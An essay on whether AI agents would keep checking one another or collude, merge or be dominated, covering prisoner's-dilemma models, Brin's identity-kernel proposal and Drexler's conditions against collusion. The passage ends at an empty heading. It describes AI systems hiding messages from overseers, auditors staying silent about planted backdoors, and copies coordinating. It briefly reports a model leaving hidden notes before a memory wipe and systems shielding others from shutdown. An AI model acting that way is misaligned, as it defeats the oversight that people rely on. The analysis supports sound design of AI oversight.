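# Would AI Systems Keep Competing With One Another? Rivalry, Collusion and Merger Among AI Agents

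## What rivalry between AI systems means and how it can end

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as booking travel, writing software or keeping accounts. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on vast amounts of text. People can't check everything these agents produce, so one option is to have a second agent check the first. For example, a company might have one agent keep its books and another audit them. The audit is useful only if the auditor would report any faults it found. An auditor that passes over a false entry may be worse than no auditor, because the company then trusts its books more than it should.

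Mild versions of this arrangement already exist. In the Researcher tool of its Copilot assistant, Microsoft offers a setting in which OpenAI's GPT writes a report and Anthropic's Claude checks the draft's structure, completeness and citations. It would matter little there if Claude held back a criticism of GPT. But some writers hope to keep very powerful AI systems in check in much the same way, by having them compete with and report on one another, and this depends on the systems staying rivals. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that several promising safety methods also already rely on AI systems not cooperating. These include adversarial training, in which one system may search for inputs that make another misbehave, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise work that people can't check alone.

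### Rivalry and collusion

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In the accounting example, the company is the principal of both agents. When two companies' agents negotiate a contract, each agent has its own principal. AI systems are rivals when they pursue separate aims, decide separately, and gain from exposing or outdoing one another. Two agents that take orders from a common planner aren't rivals, even if they have different job titles, because they don't decide separately. An auditor that decides alone but gains nothing by finding a fault has no particular reason to look hard for one.

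Collusion is cooperation, usually secret, that benefits the agents involved at the expense of the people they serve or of other participants. In explicit collusion the agents communicate, as when the owners of two petrol stations on opposite corners meet and fix a price. Collusion is tacit if the owners never discuss prices but each learns over some months that the other matches every price cut by the same afternoon, so both stop cutting.

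The two are harder to tell apart in AI systems, because the systems may communicate in ways that people don't recognise as communication, such as hiding a message inside innocent-looking text (steganography). Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Motwani and colleagues in which one LLM had to pass a secret to another while an equally capable overseer read the text. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 showed no such ability. The experimenters had told the models to do this, so the results don't show whether models are inclined to do it. But nobody had trained the models in steganography, the stronger models did better, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

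Two agents' choices can also align without any communication between them, because the same training shaped both. It may be odd to say that such agents intend to collude, and it is odd to say that simple pricing programs intend anything. This is a good reason to define collusion by who gains and who loses.

Two agents have nothing to gain from colluding if their interests are completely opposed, so that every gain to one is an equal loss to the other. The company could try to get close to complete opposition by rewarding the auditor for each fault it finds and penalising the bookkeeper by the same amount. But few real situations involve completely opposed interests. If both agents also do better when no human inspector visits, they could both gain from colluding to avoid an inspection.

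### Three ways for rivalry to end

The bookkeeper and the auditor might collude while remaining two agents with two sets of instructions. The auditor would keep producing reports, but they would be worthless. Or the agents might merge, either by being replaced with a single system or by binding themselves to a joint policy and acting as one. Or one agent might come to dominate, so that nothing the other finds can hurt it. If the bookkeeper can switch off the auditor, for example, the auditor no longer acts as a check, even if the two remain hostile.

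These endings differ in how easily they can be reversed. A colluding agent can still defect (break with the coalition for its own gain), and the company can try to tempt it to do so. After a merger, no separate agent is left to defect. Under domination, a weaker agent may be willing to expose the stronger one, but doing so makes no difference.

Merger or domination on a large enough scale produces what the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, called a singleton. This is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain. If only two of ten AI systems merge, nine remain, and most of the rivalry survives.

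Bostrom describes several routes to a singleton. One agency might gain a decisive technological lead and use it to stop the others from catching up. A singleton could also arise without conquest, if all sufficiently advanced agents came to hold the same values or if a self-enforcing code spread among them. Such a code might require its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. Once enough agents follow it and can monitor one another, joining benefits even agents that had no prior interest in the code. This would look much like collusion at first, but it would end in a single agency without any agents merging.

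A singleton also need not be monolithic. It could contain many independent agents with different goals, as a liberal democracy does. So we can't tell whether rivalry has survived by counting the AI systems in operation, because even a million agents could be competing only over matters that the singleton leaves open to them.

Bostrom did not think singletons were inherently bad. He thought it more likely than not that one would eventually form, and that a good one could prevent arms races. But he worried that a singleton would concentrate risk. When a single state goes bad, its neighbours may outcompete it, take in its emigrants or give its reformers a model to copy, but a singleton has no neighbours. The same reasoning, on a smaller scale, supports having a second AI system audit the first.

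### The prisoner's dilemma

Whether agents collude depends a good deal on what each would gain by betraying the others. The standard model for this is the prisoner's dilemma, from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes Tanya and Cinque, who are held in separate cells after a bank robbery. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both get only token sentences on firearms charges.

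Two AI agents can take the prisoners' place. Each has a fault in its own work, and each audits the other. Keeping silent about the other's fault counts as cooperating (with the other agent, not with the company), and reporting it counts as defecting. Agent A's payoff comes first in each box.

| | B keeps silent | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps silent | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

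Any payoffs in this order would make the game a prisoner's dilemma: the temptation to report a silent partner (5) is highest, followed by the reward for mutual silence (3), the punishment for mutual reporting (1), and the sucker's payoff for staying silent alone (0).

If B keeps silent, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping silent. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping silent. A does better to report in both cases, and since the game is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore report and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept silent.

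In the prisoner's dilemma, two rational players betray each other and miss an outcome that both prefer. Most discussions treat this as a misfortune, but it gives the prosecutor two convictions. A company that has its agents audit one another is in the prosecutor's position, so it would like them to report one another rather than collude.

The best-known way out of the prisoner's dilemma is repetition. Suppose the two agents audit each other every week, with a new fault each time, and both stay silent until either one reports, after which both report every week. An agent that breaks the silence gains 2 in that week (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 in every later week (1 instead of 3). The first later week cancels the gain, and each week after that adds to a net loss. Silence can therefore be stable if each agent can see what the other did, expects to meet it again, and gives later payoffs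 enough weight, a condition that economists express as a formula for firms that set prices repeatedly. This is the simplest form of tacit collusion, since the agents don't need to communicate.

Repetition doesn't guarantee silence, because if each agent expects the other to report every week, its best reply is to report every week too. A known final round also makes collusion harder. In the last week there is no future cooperation to protect, so both agents report. Both can foresee this, so they have nothing to gain from silence the week before and report then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier week, back to the first. But people who play long games with a known end act much as they do when the end is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. A company that replaces its auditing agent on a fixed schedule therefore probably gets some protection against collusion, but less than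 it would in theory.

### Who bears the cost

The agents' silence is bad because it harms the company, which the payoff table leaves out. In another setting, everyone would want the agents to show the same restraint and return favours in the same way. Hammond and colleagues simulated two self-driving cars that had to make way for an emergency vehicle. They trained one model on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on a convention, labelled Indian, of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. In that setting, the failure to cooperate would harm the patient in the ambulance.

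So building agents that never cooperate is not a solution. *Institutional AI* (2026) summarises a 2026 survey of anti-collusion measures by Idowu and colleagues, which lists the boundary between harmful collusion and beneficial cooperation among the open problems. Someone who sees only the messages between two agents may be unable to tell which is happening, because the harm from collusion falls on a third party outside the conversation.

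### How AI systems differ from human rivals

Game theorists developed most of these ideas with people and firms in mind. AI systems differ from both in ways that sometimes help collusion and sometimes hinder it.

AI systems are easy to copy. A developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of running instances, and many products that look distinct derive from the same model. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, warn that copying the same agent within and between firms can make mistakes correlated. Suppose an AI bookkeeper gets one entry in ten wrong and an AI auditor overlooks one error in ten. If their lapses are independent, one entry in a hundred is wrong and unreported. If the auditor shares the bookkeeper's model and overlooks exactly the errors the bookkeeper makes, the figure is one in ten, and the company is hardly better off than if the two had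 colluded.

Copying also changes the reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma. An agent that faces a near-copy might reason that the copy will probably choose as it does. If the two choices match with probability *p*, the payoffs above give an average of 3*p* for silence and 5(1 − *p*) + *p*, or 5 − 4*p*, for reporting. Silence has the higher average payoff once *p* exceeds 5/7, about 71%, even if the agents play only once and exchange no messages. The objection is that A's choice doesn't cause B's, so A still gets more by reporting, whatever B does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both views still have committed defenders. The company most needs to know how its agents actually reason, which it can't learn from philosophy.

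An operator can also reset an AI system, which no employer can do to an accountant. Punishment in a repeated game works only if somebody remembers the offence, so wiping an agent's memory between audits removes the basis for it. The wipe may not always work. Hadfield and Koh cite a safety test in which Claude, anticipating a memory wipe, tried to leave hidden notes for future instances of itself. Resetting can also make enforcement harder, since an agent with a bad record could come back as a fresh copy under a new name. Human markets rely on registered identities and on records such as credit ratings, but Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no such infrastructure yet.

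A principal can also inspect an agent by reading its code and testing it on staged cases thousands of times. This falls well short of showing what the agent will do, because the inner workings of large neural networks are still mostly not understood. Agents may be able to inspect one another in the same way, which human conspirators have never been able to do. If two programs can read each other's code, each can cooperate on the condition that the other would too, and this can make mutual cooperation stable even in a single round. However, two badly written programs of this kind can get stuck in a loop, each waiting for the other.

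### Rival companies and rival systems

AI systems are not necessarily rivals just because the companies that make or use them compete. Suppose two retail chains compete for the same customers but use copies of the same pricing agent, bought from one vendor. Hadfield and Koh raise the possibility of "backdoor collusion", in which a vendor sells agents that are good at keeping prices above the competitive level. Each chain would have reason to buy, because the agents earn it more money, and the chains' managers would never need to speak to one another.

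One company can also run many AI systems against one another. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes a Model Council mode that gives several research agents the same question so that the user can compare the results. OpenAI and Anthropic compete hard, but in Researcher their models work for the same user. Comparison alone doesn't make the agents rivals, since an agent may gain nothing by exposing another's error. A designer could reward agents for exposing errors, however, and an AI company creates rivalry without any outside competitor when it sets one of its own models to attack another.

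The number of AI companies is therefore a poor measure of rivalry among AI systems. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which falling coordination costs shift an economy quite suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. Those few firms could still run thousands of opposed agents on different models, while a hundred small firms that rent the same model might have no rivalry among their agents. However, a company that sets one of its agents to audit another can stop the audit whenever the findings become inconvenient.

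## David Brin's proposal that AI systems police one another

David Brin, a physicist and science-fiction writer, wants AI systems to keep checking one another even if the companies that built them lose control. In *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, an essay in WIRED (2023), he proposed that they become separate individuals that each gain by exposing the others' misconduct. He developed the idea in a book, *AIlien Minds* (March 2026).

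In the WIRED essay, Brin argues from history that the only way anyone has ever restrained powerful people who cheat or prey on others is by making them compete under rules. A lawyer looks for weaknesses in the other side's case because she wants to win, and a scientist checks a rival's experiment partly because he hopes it is wrong. Neither has to be especially virtuous. Brin calls this reciprocal accountability, and he finds it in markets, science, democracy, courts and sports. He admits that it has never worked perfectly and that cheats always threaten it.

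He wants to apply the method to AI because he expects that AI systems will soon act too fast for people to follow, and that only other AI systems will be quick enough to catch the ones that lie. He has little faith in the alternatives. Regulation needs wide agreement and moves slowly, and capable systems would find ways around built-in ethical codes, as human rulers did with ancient law. In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt from the book in Metro Silicon Valley, Brin recalls that a research pause did work in 1975, when genetic engineers stopped their experiments for about six months to agree on safety rules. But there were few laboratories then and everyone knew who they were, and he sees no prospect of the same conditions in AI.

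The idea is older than the essay. An undated post from the Foresight Institute, *Mind Children*, quotes an earlier piece in which Brin hoped that people would one day look up at many powerful minds "contending with each other, politely, and under civil rules". The post's writer credits the idea to the roboticist Hans Moravec, whose book of the same name had appeared nearly 20 years before, and could think of no earlier or more influential account.

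### Three forms that Brin rejects

Brin thinks that most experts expect AI to take one of three forms, and that none of them would allow real rivalry.

Some expect a few institutions, such as Microsoft, Google or the Chinese state, to run all the powerful AI systems. Brin likens this to feudalism, with the institutions as castles. He wrote in a follow-up on his blog, *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?* (2023), that AI systems can't be rivals while a corporation or a politburo controls them. That goes too far, although AI systems within one company can be rivals only if the company allows it.

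Others expect AI systems to spread without limit by copying and dividing themselves. Brin calls this "the blob" and compares it to chaos. Nobody could hold such a system to account, because there would be no fixed party to blame. Deleting the copy that committed a fraud would achieve little if a thousand others kept running.

The remaining expectation is that AI systems will all merge into a single system like Skynet in the *Terminator* films. Brin compares this outcome to despotism. The merged system would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with no rivals to expose it.

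Brin wants AI systems to become "discretely defined, separated individuals of relatively equal competitive strength," a process he calls individuation. The systems have to be separate so that each can be held accountable for what it does, and roughly equal so that none can silence the rest.

### How the mechanism would work

In his WIRED essay, Brin first proposes that every AI above some level of ability register a "true name", a term he takes from the novelist Vernor Vinge. Because another system could forge a name, he considers recording names on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly so that nobody can quietly alter an entry. He worries that blockchains are secure only according to human theories, which AI systems may surpass.

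Brin would therefore tie each identity to a physical object. To earn people's trust, an AI would keep a "Soul Kernel" in a specific piece of hardware memory in one computer, though the rest of the program could run anywhere. He compares the kernel to the driver's licence in your wallet, which proves who you are wherever your attention is.

Anyone dealing with the AI, including clients and rival AI systems, could then query, or "ping", the kernel to confirm that the process belongs to a registered individual. They would refuse to do business with anything that failed the check, and Brin expects such refusals to spread much faster than legislation. An AI could lose its kernel if a court ruled against it or the owner of the host computer disowned it. It would then have to find another trusted host, offer a better version of itself, or live as an outlaw. AI systems below the level that required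 a kernel would still need a registered AI to vouch for them.

Finally, an AI that stopped misconduct by exposing it might be rewarded with more memory, more processing power or access to physical resources, much as a cartel member can get leniency for informing on the others. Nobody would have to list the forbidden acts in advance. Brin wants the definition of bad behaviour to change over time, with people continuing to have a say in it.

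Brin borrows an example from Guy Huntington, an identity consultant, who imagines a diagnostic system called MedBot that needs patients' data and whose functions may change within seconds. Under Brin's scheme, a hospital would ping MedBot's kernel and log its name before opening any records. If MedBot then sold some of the data, a rival that found it on sale could report it. The hospital's log would link the data to MedBot, and other hospitals would stop dealing with MedBot. The rival would get its reward and perhaps MedBot's contracts. Without the kernel, MedBot could avoid these consequences by returning under a new name.

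The hospital has its own reason to insist on a ping, because it would suffer much of the harm from a leak. Refusal to deal is less reliable when the harm falls on someone else. A business that wanted to flood a competitor with fake reviews would prefer an AI that nobody could trace, and might well pay extra for one. Brin faults regulation because anyone who finds it inconvenient can opt out, but people could opt out of pinging for the same reason.

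### What Brin added in 2026

The essay did not explain how accusations would be heard. In *Claude answers GPT re ailien minds. And the winner is* (2026), Brin posted what Anthropic's Claude had written about the book and called it accurate. According to Claude, the book proposes "disputation arenas", formal contests modelled on courtrooms, peer review and markets, in which opponents test AI systems and proposals for governing them. A clear victory, a compromise or a productive stalemate would count as a useful result.

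The book also relies heavily on biology. A cell needs a membrane to keep what it gains, and Brin thinks an AI needs an identity for much the same reason. In a comment below Claude's account, Brin wrote that incentives for accountability work only if the entities have individuality.

Brin now gives reproduction as much weight as identity. In notes on a ChatGPT review of his book, *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026), he wrote that reciprocal accountability can work only if people copy nature's methods of individuation and selective reproduction. In his 2023 follow-up, he had already suggested letting an AI that grew larger and behaved well earn the right to reproduce by splitting into smaller systems that could still compete fairly.

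Brin suggested that AI systems could reproduce "by either meiosis or mitosis", and the choice matters more than he indicates. In mitosis, a cell divides into two genetically identical cells. If successful AI systems did the same, copies of a few winners would gradually fill the population, and they would tend to miss the same faults. Meiosis produces cells with half of a parent's genes, which then combine with half of another parent's. Combining AI systems in a similar way might preserve the variety that Brin's scheme needs, although two rivals with joint offspring would also share an interest.

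Brin also added that only the topmost AI systems could call themselves "I", and that they would have to earn this by criticising each other's worthiness. In an interview for Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), he called for mandatory digital licences for every agent. This is stricter than the essay, which would let registered AI systems vouch for weaker ones.

He has also argued against simply locking AI systems up. In a May 2026 update to *AIlien Minds*, Brin discussed a cloud provider that offers Google's Gemini on a single server with no outside connection. He thinks that isolation creates an incentive to escape, and that the systems that do escape will be the ancestors of all that follow. That prediction holds only if escaped systems can keep running and copying themselves, which takes computing power they would have to buy or steal. Individuation wouldn't remove the incentive,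 because an AI about to lose its kernel would have as much reason to escape as one on a sealed server.

### Why AI systems would take part

An AI powerful enough to police its rivals may also be powerful enough to ignore the arrangement, but Brin gives two reasons why it might not.

The WIRED essay credits the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf with one incentive, the prospect of citizenship. No society could sensibly give a vote to an AI that a bank controls, or to one that can make a million copies of itself before polling day. A limited number of separate, individual AIs might qualify.

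This would only persuade AI systems that wanted to belong. Michael Anissimov, replying to Brin's earlier piece, objected that many possible minds wouldn't care about an invitation to join a society. The human wish to belong evolved over millions of years of life in groups, and he thought AI systems would lack it unless somebody built it in. Anissimov was writing before LLMs, which learn from human writing and may pick up a similar wish. The Foresight Institute post argues instead that it doesn't matter whether AI systems feel grateful, because the advantages of civilisation are so great that a rational AI would have no choice but to join.

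Brin's second reason is similar. In *Contemplating Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that open, competitive societies have produced far more wealth and discovery than hierarchies, and that intelligent systems are bound to notice. He also cites the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in such a large and old universe. Brin suspects that most civilisations stagnate under rigid hierarchies, and that AI systems might see this and deliberately try something else. But his explanation of the paradox is as speculative as the prediction about AI it is meant to support. A cautious AI could just as well conclude that we see no other civilisations because competition destroys them.

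AI systems could easily divide themselves into independent units, but Brin himself thinks they may find it hard to keep the units separate enough to "truly and sincerely compete". He also admits that diversity is inconvenient for any system that already dominates.

### A threshold game

Even if Brin is right and every AI system prefers a competitive order, the systems might still fail to defend it. Imagine ten AI systems facing an eleventh that is trying to dominate them. Each of the ten can resist, but doing so loses it 2 points, perhaps because it uses computing power on an investigation or risks retaliation. If at least six resist, the attempt fails and all ten gain 5 points, including those that did not resist. If fewer than six resist, the attempt succeeds and those that resisted have lost their 2 points for nothing.

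| | At least six pay | Fewer than six pay |
|---|---|---|
| A system that pays | 3 | −2 |
| A system that doesn't pay | 5 | 0 |

Suppose exactly six systems contribute. Each of them gets 3, and if any one of them stopped contributing, the defence would collapse and that system would get 0. Each of the other four gets 5, and would get only 3 if it contributed. No system does better by changing its choice, so this outcome is stable. The outcome where nobody contributes is also stable, because a system that contributed alone would lose 2 and achieve nothing. The ten systems then get a total of 0 instead of 38.

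No other number is stable. With seven or more payers, any one of them could stop paying and leave it to the others. With one to five, each payer loses 2 and gains nothing by it.

The result therefore depends on what each system expects the others to do. A system that contributes always gives up 2, and its contribution gains it 5 only if exactly five of the other nine also contribute. Contributing therefore makes sense only if the chance of that exceeds 2/5, or 40%. If the other nine decide independently, each contributing with probability *q*, the chance is 126*q*⁵(1 − *q*)⁴, which is never more than about 26%. So if ten systems all value rivalry but have no way to arrange who will defend it, each does best not to contribute.

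The ten systems could settle who contributes to the defence by talking, or by deciding in turn. If each system can see the earlier decisions, the first four can decline, and the last six will then contribute because each knows the defence will fail without its help. This supports Brin's emphasis on openness. But the defence would fail if even one of the last six were mistaken or bribed. The ability to form a joint plan against a dominator is also what the ten would need to collude against people.

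Brin's rewards could help, depending on when AIs receive them. In the WIRED essay, an AI gets its reward once the harm has stopped. Suppose each AI that resists receives an extra 3 if the dominator fails. In a successful defence, resisters then get 6 and the others 5, so all ten would want to join. But a lone resister would still lose 2, so it would remain stable for nobody to resist. Giving the 3 for resisting even if the defence fails would fix this, because a lone resister would come out 1 ahead. However, it would also reward accusations that lead nowhere.

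Someone also has to hand out the rewards, and the would-be dominator must not be able to stop them. In his January 2026 post, Brin comes close to accepting this. He writes that every competitive system quickly fails unless some entity makes its regulations, and he imagines an "overmind" that would supervise AI systems lightly and otherwise let them compete. But an overmind that could stop any would-be dominator would itself be a singleton, even if a tolerant one, and the rivals would be policing one another with its permission.

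### Copies, forgeries and hosts

A reader of Brin's May update objected that a human runs on individual hardware but an AI may not, in which case it isn't an individual and Brin's solutions don't apply. The Soul Kernel partly answers this objection, because only the proof of identity has to stay in one place. But a kernel proves only which registered system is acting, so a developer could register ten copies of one model in ten data centres, and all ten would pass every identity check.

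Ten copies of the same AI might find the threshold game easy, since each could assume that the others would choose as it did. All ten would contribute and get 3 each. But if the AI trying to dominate were an eleventh copy, the ten might see no reason to resist it.

Anchoring an AI's identity in hardware makes it harder to forge, but a registered AI could still lend its identity to an unregistered system by answering pings for it. The registered AI would then be accountable for whatever that system did, which might deter it if it expected anyone to find out.

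The kernel also has to sit in a computer that somebody owns. Brin would let the owner disown an AI, which the owner could use as a threat. If three cloud companies hosted most of the kernels, an AI might hesitate to denounce a system its host owned. It could move, but only to another host with the public's trust. So the kernel could bring back the castles Brin wants to escape.

### Unequal strength and conspiracy

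Nothing guarantees that the rivals would stay roughly equal. Rewarding the best informers with computing power would make them stronger, and probably better at informing. Brin's remedy is to split AIs that grow too large, but an AI that had outgrown the rest might prefer to stay large, and the others might be unable to force it to split.

A reader warned Brin of an arms race among competing AI systems, and said that competitive games need rules and referees. Brin agreed, and said that politics exists to set such rules. He also expects some AI systems to try to dominate by cheating. He responds that "there comes a point when you must trust your children", which is hard to reconcile with a proposal meant to work without trust.

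Others have objected that AI systems would conspire with one another. In a comment that a reader quoted under the same post, Brin asked why anyone would assume that, and suggested that the objectors were imagining what they would do themselves. His question is fair, although some AI systems have shielded others from shutdown in experiments. Rivalry can also end without a conspiracy, as in the threshold game, where the dominator wins if nobody acts.

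### False accusations and who judges

Rewards for denouncing rivals make false accusations profitable unless failed accusations carry a penalty. Let *R* be the reward for an accusation that the judges uphold and *F* the penalty for one that they reject. If they wrongly uphold one false accusation in ten, a liar can expect to gain *R*/10 and lose 9*F*/10, so any penalty above *R*/9 makes lying unprofitable. If they correctly uphold eight true accusations in ten, an honest accuser still gains on average as long as the penalty is below 4*R*, so a wide range of penalties would deter liars without deterring honest accusers. But if the judges can't tell true accusations from false ones, and uphold half of each, any penalty that deters liars also deters honest accusers.

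So a great deal depends on the judges, and in the WIRED essay Brin declines to say who they would be or how they would work. He doesn't think he is wise enough to design a court for such minds. Human judges would have to assess conduct that Brin expects to be too fast for them to follow, and AI judges would have rivals and allies of their own. Still, misconduct may be much easier to confirm than to discover. The hospital might never have noticed MedBot's leak, but it could confirm it quickly once a rival had pointed to the data. Such tips don't help with misconduct that only an AI can understand.

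Brin's blog contains a small trial of the idea. A reader, Richard Bliss, asked ChatGPT about *AIlien Minds*, and Brin complained that the answers missed the book's core points. Bliss then gave Claude the whole book, along with ChatGPT's answers and Brin's complaints. Claude listed ChatGPT's failings, most of them fair, including that it had never mentioned individuation. Brin was impressed, though he conceded that the comparison wasn't exactly fair because Claude had already seen his complaints. Claude also wrote that ChatGPT hadn't mentioned adversarial testing in any form, but ChatGPT had mentioned "competing systems auditing each other". Brin didn't correct this error, although he had written the book and annotated ChatGPT's answers himself.

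## Eric Drexler's conditions against collusion and Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection

Like Brin, the engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his books on nanotechnology, wants AI systems to check one another. Brin wants them to become lasting individuals with reputations to protect, but Drexler would prefer them to treat each task as if it were their first. In section 20 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, he argues that people could get trustworthy answers from a group of AI systems without trusting any one of them. He restated the argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990.

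Drexler was answering a common objection to using AI systems to check one another. If people ask a very capable AI how to make AI safe, the answer may be a trap, so they ask another AI to check it. According to the objection, the checker would join in the deception, and so would any additional checkers. Drexler thinks this is far too sweeping. He grants that the systems may be superintelligent (far more capable than people) and may have undesirable aims of their own. But he assumes that developers control what information each system receives, and he limits the argument to what Bostrom calls oracles, which answer questions rather than act in the world. The argument still covers many uses of AI, because an answer can be a plan.

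### Six pairs of conditions

Drexler lists conditions that help collusion and pairs each with an opposite that hinders it. His 2019 list had five pairs, and he later added one about communication.

| Helps collusion | Hinders collusion |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| Collusion works even if some members defect | Collusion fails unless every member takes part |
| Similar systems, with shared histories and aims | Diverse systems, some with opposed aims |
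| Any system can communicate with any other | Information flows only through limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | One-off decisions that the others mostly can't observe |
| All the systems know these circumstances, and know that the others know | The systems lack this shared knowledge |

A government might ask several AI systems to write control software for its power grid and ask others to inspect the code. One of the AI systems writing the code could hide a backdoor, a secret way to take control of the grid, and the inspectors could keep quiet about it.

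The number of inspectors matters most when a single defector can ruin the plot. If any inspector can expose the backdoor by pointing to a line of code, the plotters need every inspector to stay silent, and each extra inspector adds another that might talk. If the government decides by majority vote, the plotters need only half the inspectors on their side.

When Drexler posted his argument on the online forum LessWrong in 2022, a reader objected that dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large circle can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup. The objection is consistent with Drexler's list, since a coup doesn't need everybody. Suppose each person would independently join a plot with probability one half. A plot that needs all ten members of a group of ten has about a 0.1% chance of getting them, while a plot that needs any ten members of a group of twenty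 has a 59% chance.

Letting any one inspector raise the alarm increases the number of false alarms. If each inspector wrongly objects to 2% of sound programs, and their mistakes are independent, twenty inspectors will produce at least one false alarm on 33% of sound programs, and fifty will do so on 64%. The government therefore needs a way to check alarms with little effort. A suspicious line of code is easier to check than a subtle flaw in an economic forecast.

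Diversity matters because two inspectors with the same training may well make the same decision about whether to keep quiet. If a different company trained an inspector to find faults in this writer's code, that inspector has less in common with the writer and more to gain by reporting what it finds.

Limits on communication make it harder for inspectors to agree on which flaw to ignore. If an inspector sees only the code, a writer has to hide any message in the code. Drexler would also deny the systems a shared clock, so they couldn't coordinate the timing of their actions. A reader doubted that anyone could meaningfully restrict communication between models that work over the internet, where he expected most of the money to be. He is probably right about those models, but the government could still inspect its grid software on isolated machines.

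Systems that interact repeatedly can collude tacitly, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but an inspector that starts each job with no record of earlier ones can't reciprocate past favours. Withholding records conflicts with Brin's proposal, because a hospital can shun MedBot only if somebody remembers what MedBot did. Perhaps people could keep the records without showing them to the systems.

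Shared knowledge matters because an inspector tempted to keep quiet has to guess what the others will do. It may not know how many other inspectors there are, whether they resemble it, or whether the government planted the backdoor as a test. The reader who doubted the limits on communication also pointed out that LLMs learn from a large part of everything ever written, so they have a great deal of knowledge in common. That probably includes Drexler's list by now. But an inspector couldn't tell from general knowledge whether this particular backdoor was a test.

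### Would engineers choose these conditions anyway?

Drexler argues that developers have ordinary engineering reasons to choose the right-hand column, even if they never think about collusion. Several different systems will offer better answers than one, and a varied set of critics will catch more mistakes. When some systems compete to propose answers and others to criticise them, their objectives are already opposed. Engineers limit the connections between components to avoid unwanted dependencies. They apply a fixed version of a model to many problems because they want stable results, and a fixed model treats each problem as new. They give each system the information its task requires, which often leaves out the general circumstances.

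Some current products fit this description, including Microsoft's Researcher, in which one company's model checks a draft by another's. But developers are also now training AI agents to coordinate on coding projects too large for any single agent, according to *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* (2026). The post argues that agents will carry this skill into situations where nobody wants it, because wanted and unwanted cooperation have much the same structure. Since being able to coordinate isn't the same as being inclined to collude, the post recommends studying the two separately. Still, a team of copies of one model that talk freely and watch one another's work over a long project meets several of the conditions in the left-hand column. Developers who want the conditions in the right-hand column may now have to give up some efficiency to get them.

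### Proposers, critics and people who choose

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes what he calls an agency architecture. AI models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, with advice from AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the plan in small steps and compete to deliver reliable results on time and within budget. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. Drexler compares this to a human organisation, which can do things that none of its members could do alone.

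For the power grid, the government might ask five different models to write the software and five more, from other developers, to look for faults. The critics would get credit for each fault that a test confirmed, and each writer would gain from exposing a fault in a rival's code. Engineers would read the surviving proposals alongside the criticisms and choose one. Another system would install it one district at a time, while a monitor compared the grid's behaviour with the writer's predictions. A backdoor would go unnoticed only if the critics, the rival writers and the monitor all missed it.

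The engineers wouldn't need to find the backdoor themselves, but they would need to recognise a sound criticism. Drexler suggests favouring proposals with clear explanations that stand up to scrutiny. He would still let the models that generate and test proposals communicate in forms that people can't read, because he thinks ordinary language is too limited for design work. This would make the limits on channels more important, because people who couldn't read the messages would need to control which systems could exchange them.

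In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler adds that his arrangement describes roles, not the systems that fill them, so large and very capable models could fill any or all of them. But if copies of one model filled every role, the writers, critics and monitor would lose the diversity he relies on. A reader thought that copies were reasonably likely to collude and that nobody knew how to prevent it. Drexler replied that designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information. He also thought some measures would work even on copies. An auditor could repeatedly restart a copy from the same saved state and vary the questions each time, which might make some kinds of lie too risky to attempt.

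### The arithmetic of a coalition

Suppose the backdoor stays secret only if every member of a coalition keeps silent, and each member does so with probability 0.95. If the members decide independently, all *n* of them keep silent with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.36 for twenty members and 0.08 for fifty.

Twenty copies of one model may all make the same choice. The coalition then holds with probability 0.95, and adding thirty more copies makes no difference. If the twenty systems are five copies each of four different models, and copies always act alike, they count as four independent members and the coalition holds with probability 0.81. So the government should count how many of its inspectors decide independently, which may be far fewer than the number it is running.

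Adding members also does much less to break up a coalition when each member is very reliable. If each keeps silent with probability 0.999, a coalition of fifty holds with probability 0.95. To push a coalition's chance of holding below 1%, the government would need 90 independent members if each were 95% reliable, but 4,603 if each were 99.9% reliable.

A member's reliability also depends partly on what it expects of the others. Suppose each member gets 10 if everyone keeps silent, 5 if it reports the backdoor, and 0 if it keeps silent while another member reports. In a coalition of twenty, a member that thinks each of the others is 95% reliable can expect 10 × 0.95¹⁹, or about 3.8, from silence, so it does better to report. The others can reason in the same way, so the coalition collapses. But if every member is certain of the rest, each can expect 10 from silence, and the coalition is stable.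 Silence is the better choice only if a member thinks each of the other nineteen is more than 96.4% reliable, or more than 98.6% in a coalition of fifty.

In the threshold game, ten AI systems failed to resist a dominator because each doubted that enough of the others would act. Similar doubts protect people here, because the plot works only if every system joins.

### Yudkowsky's objection

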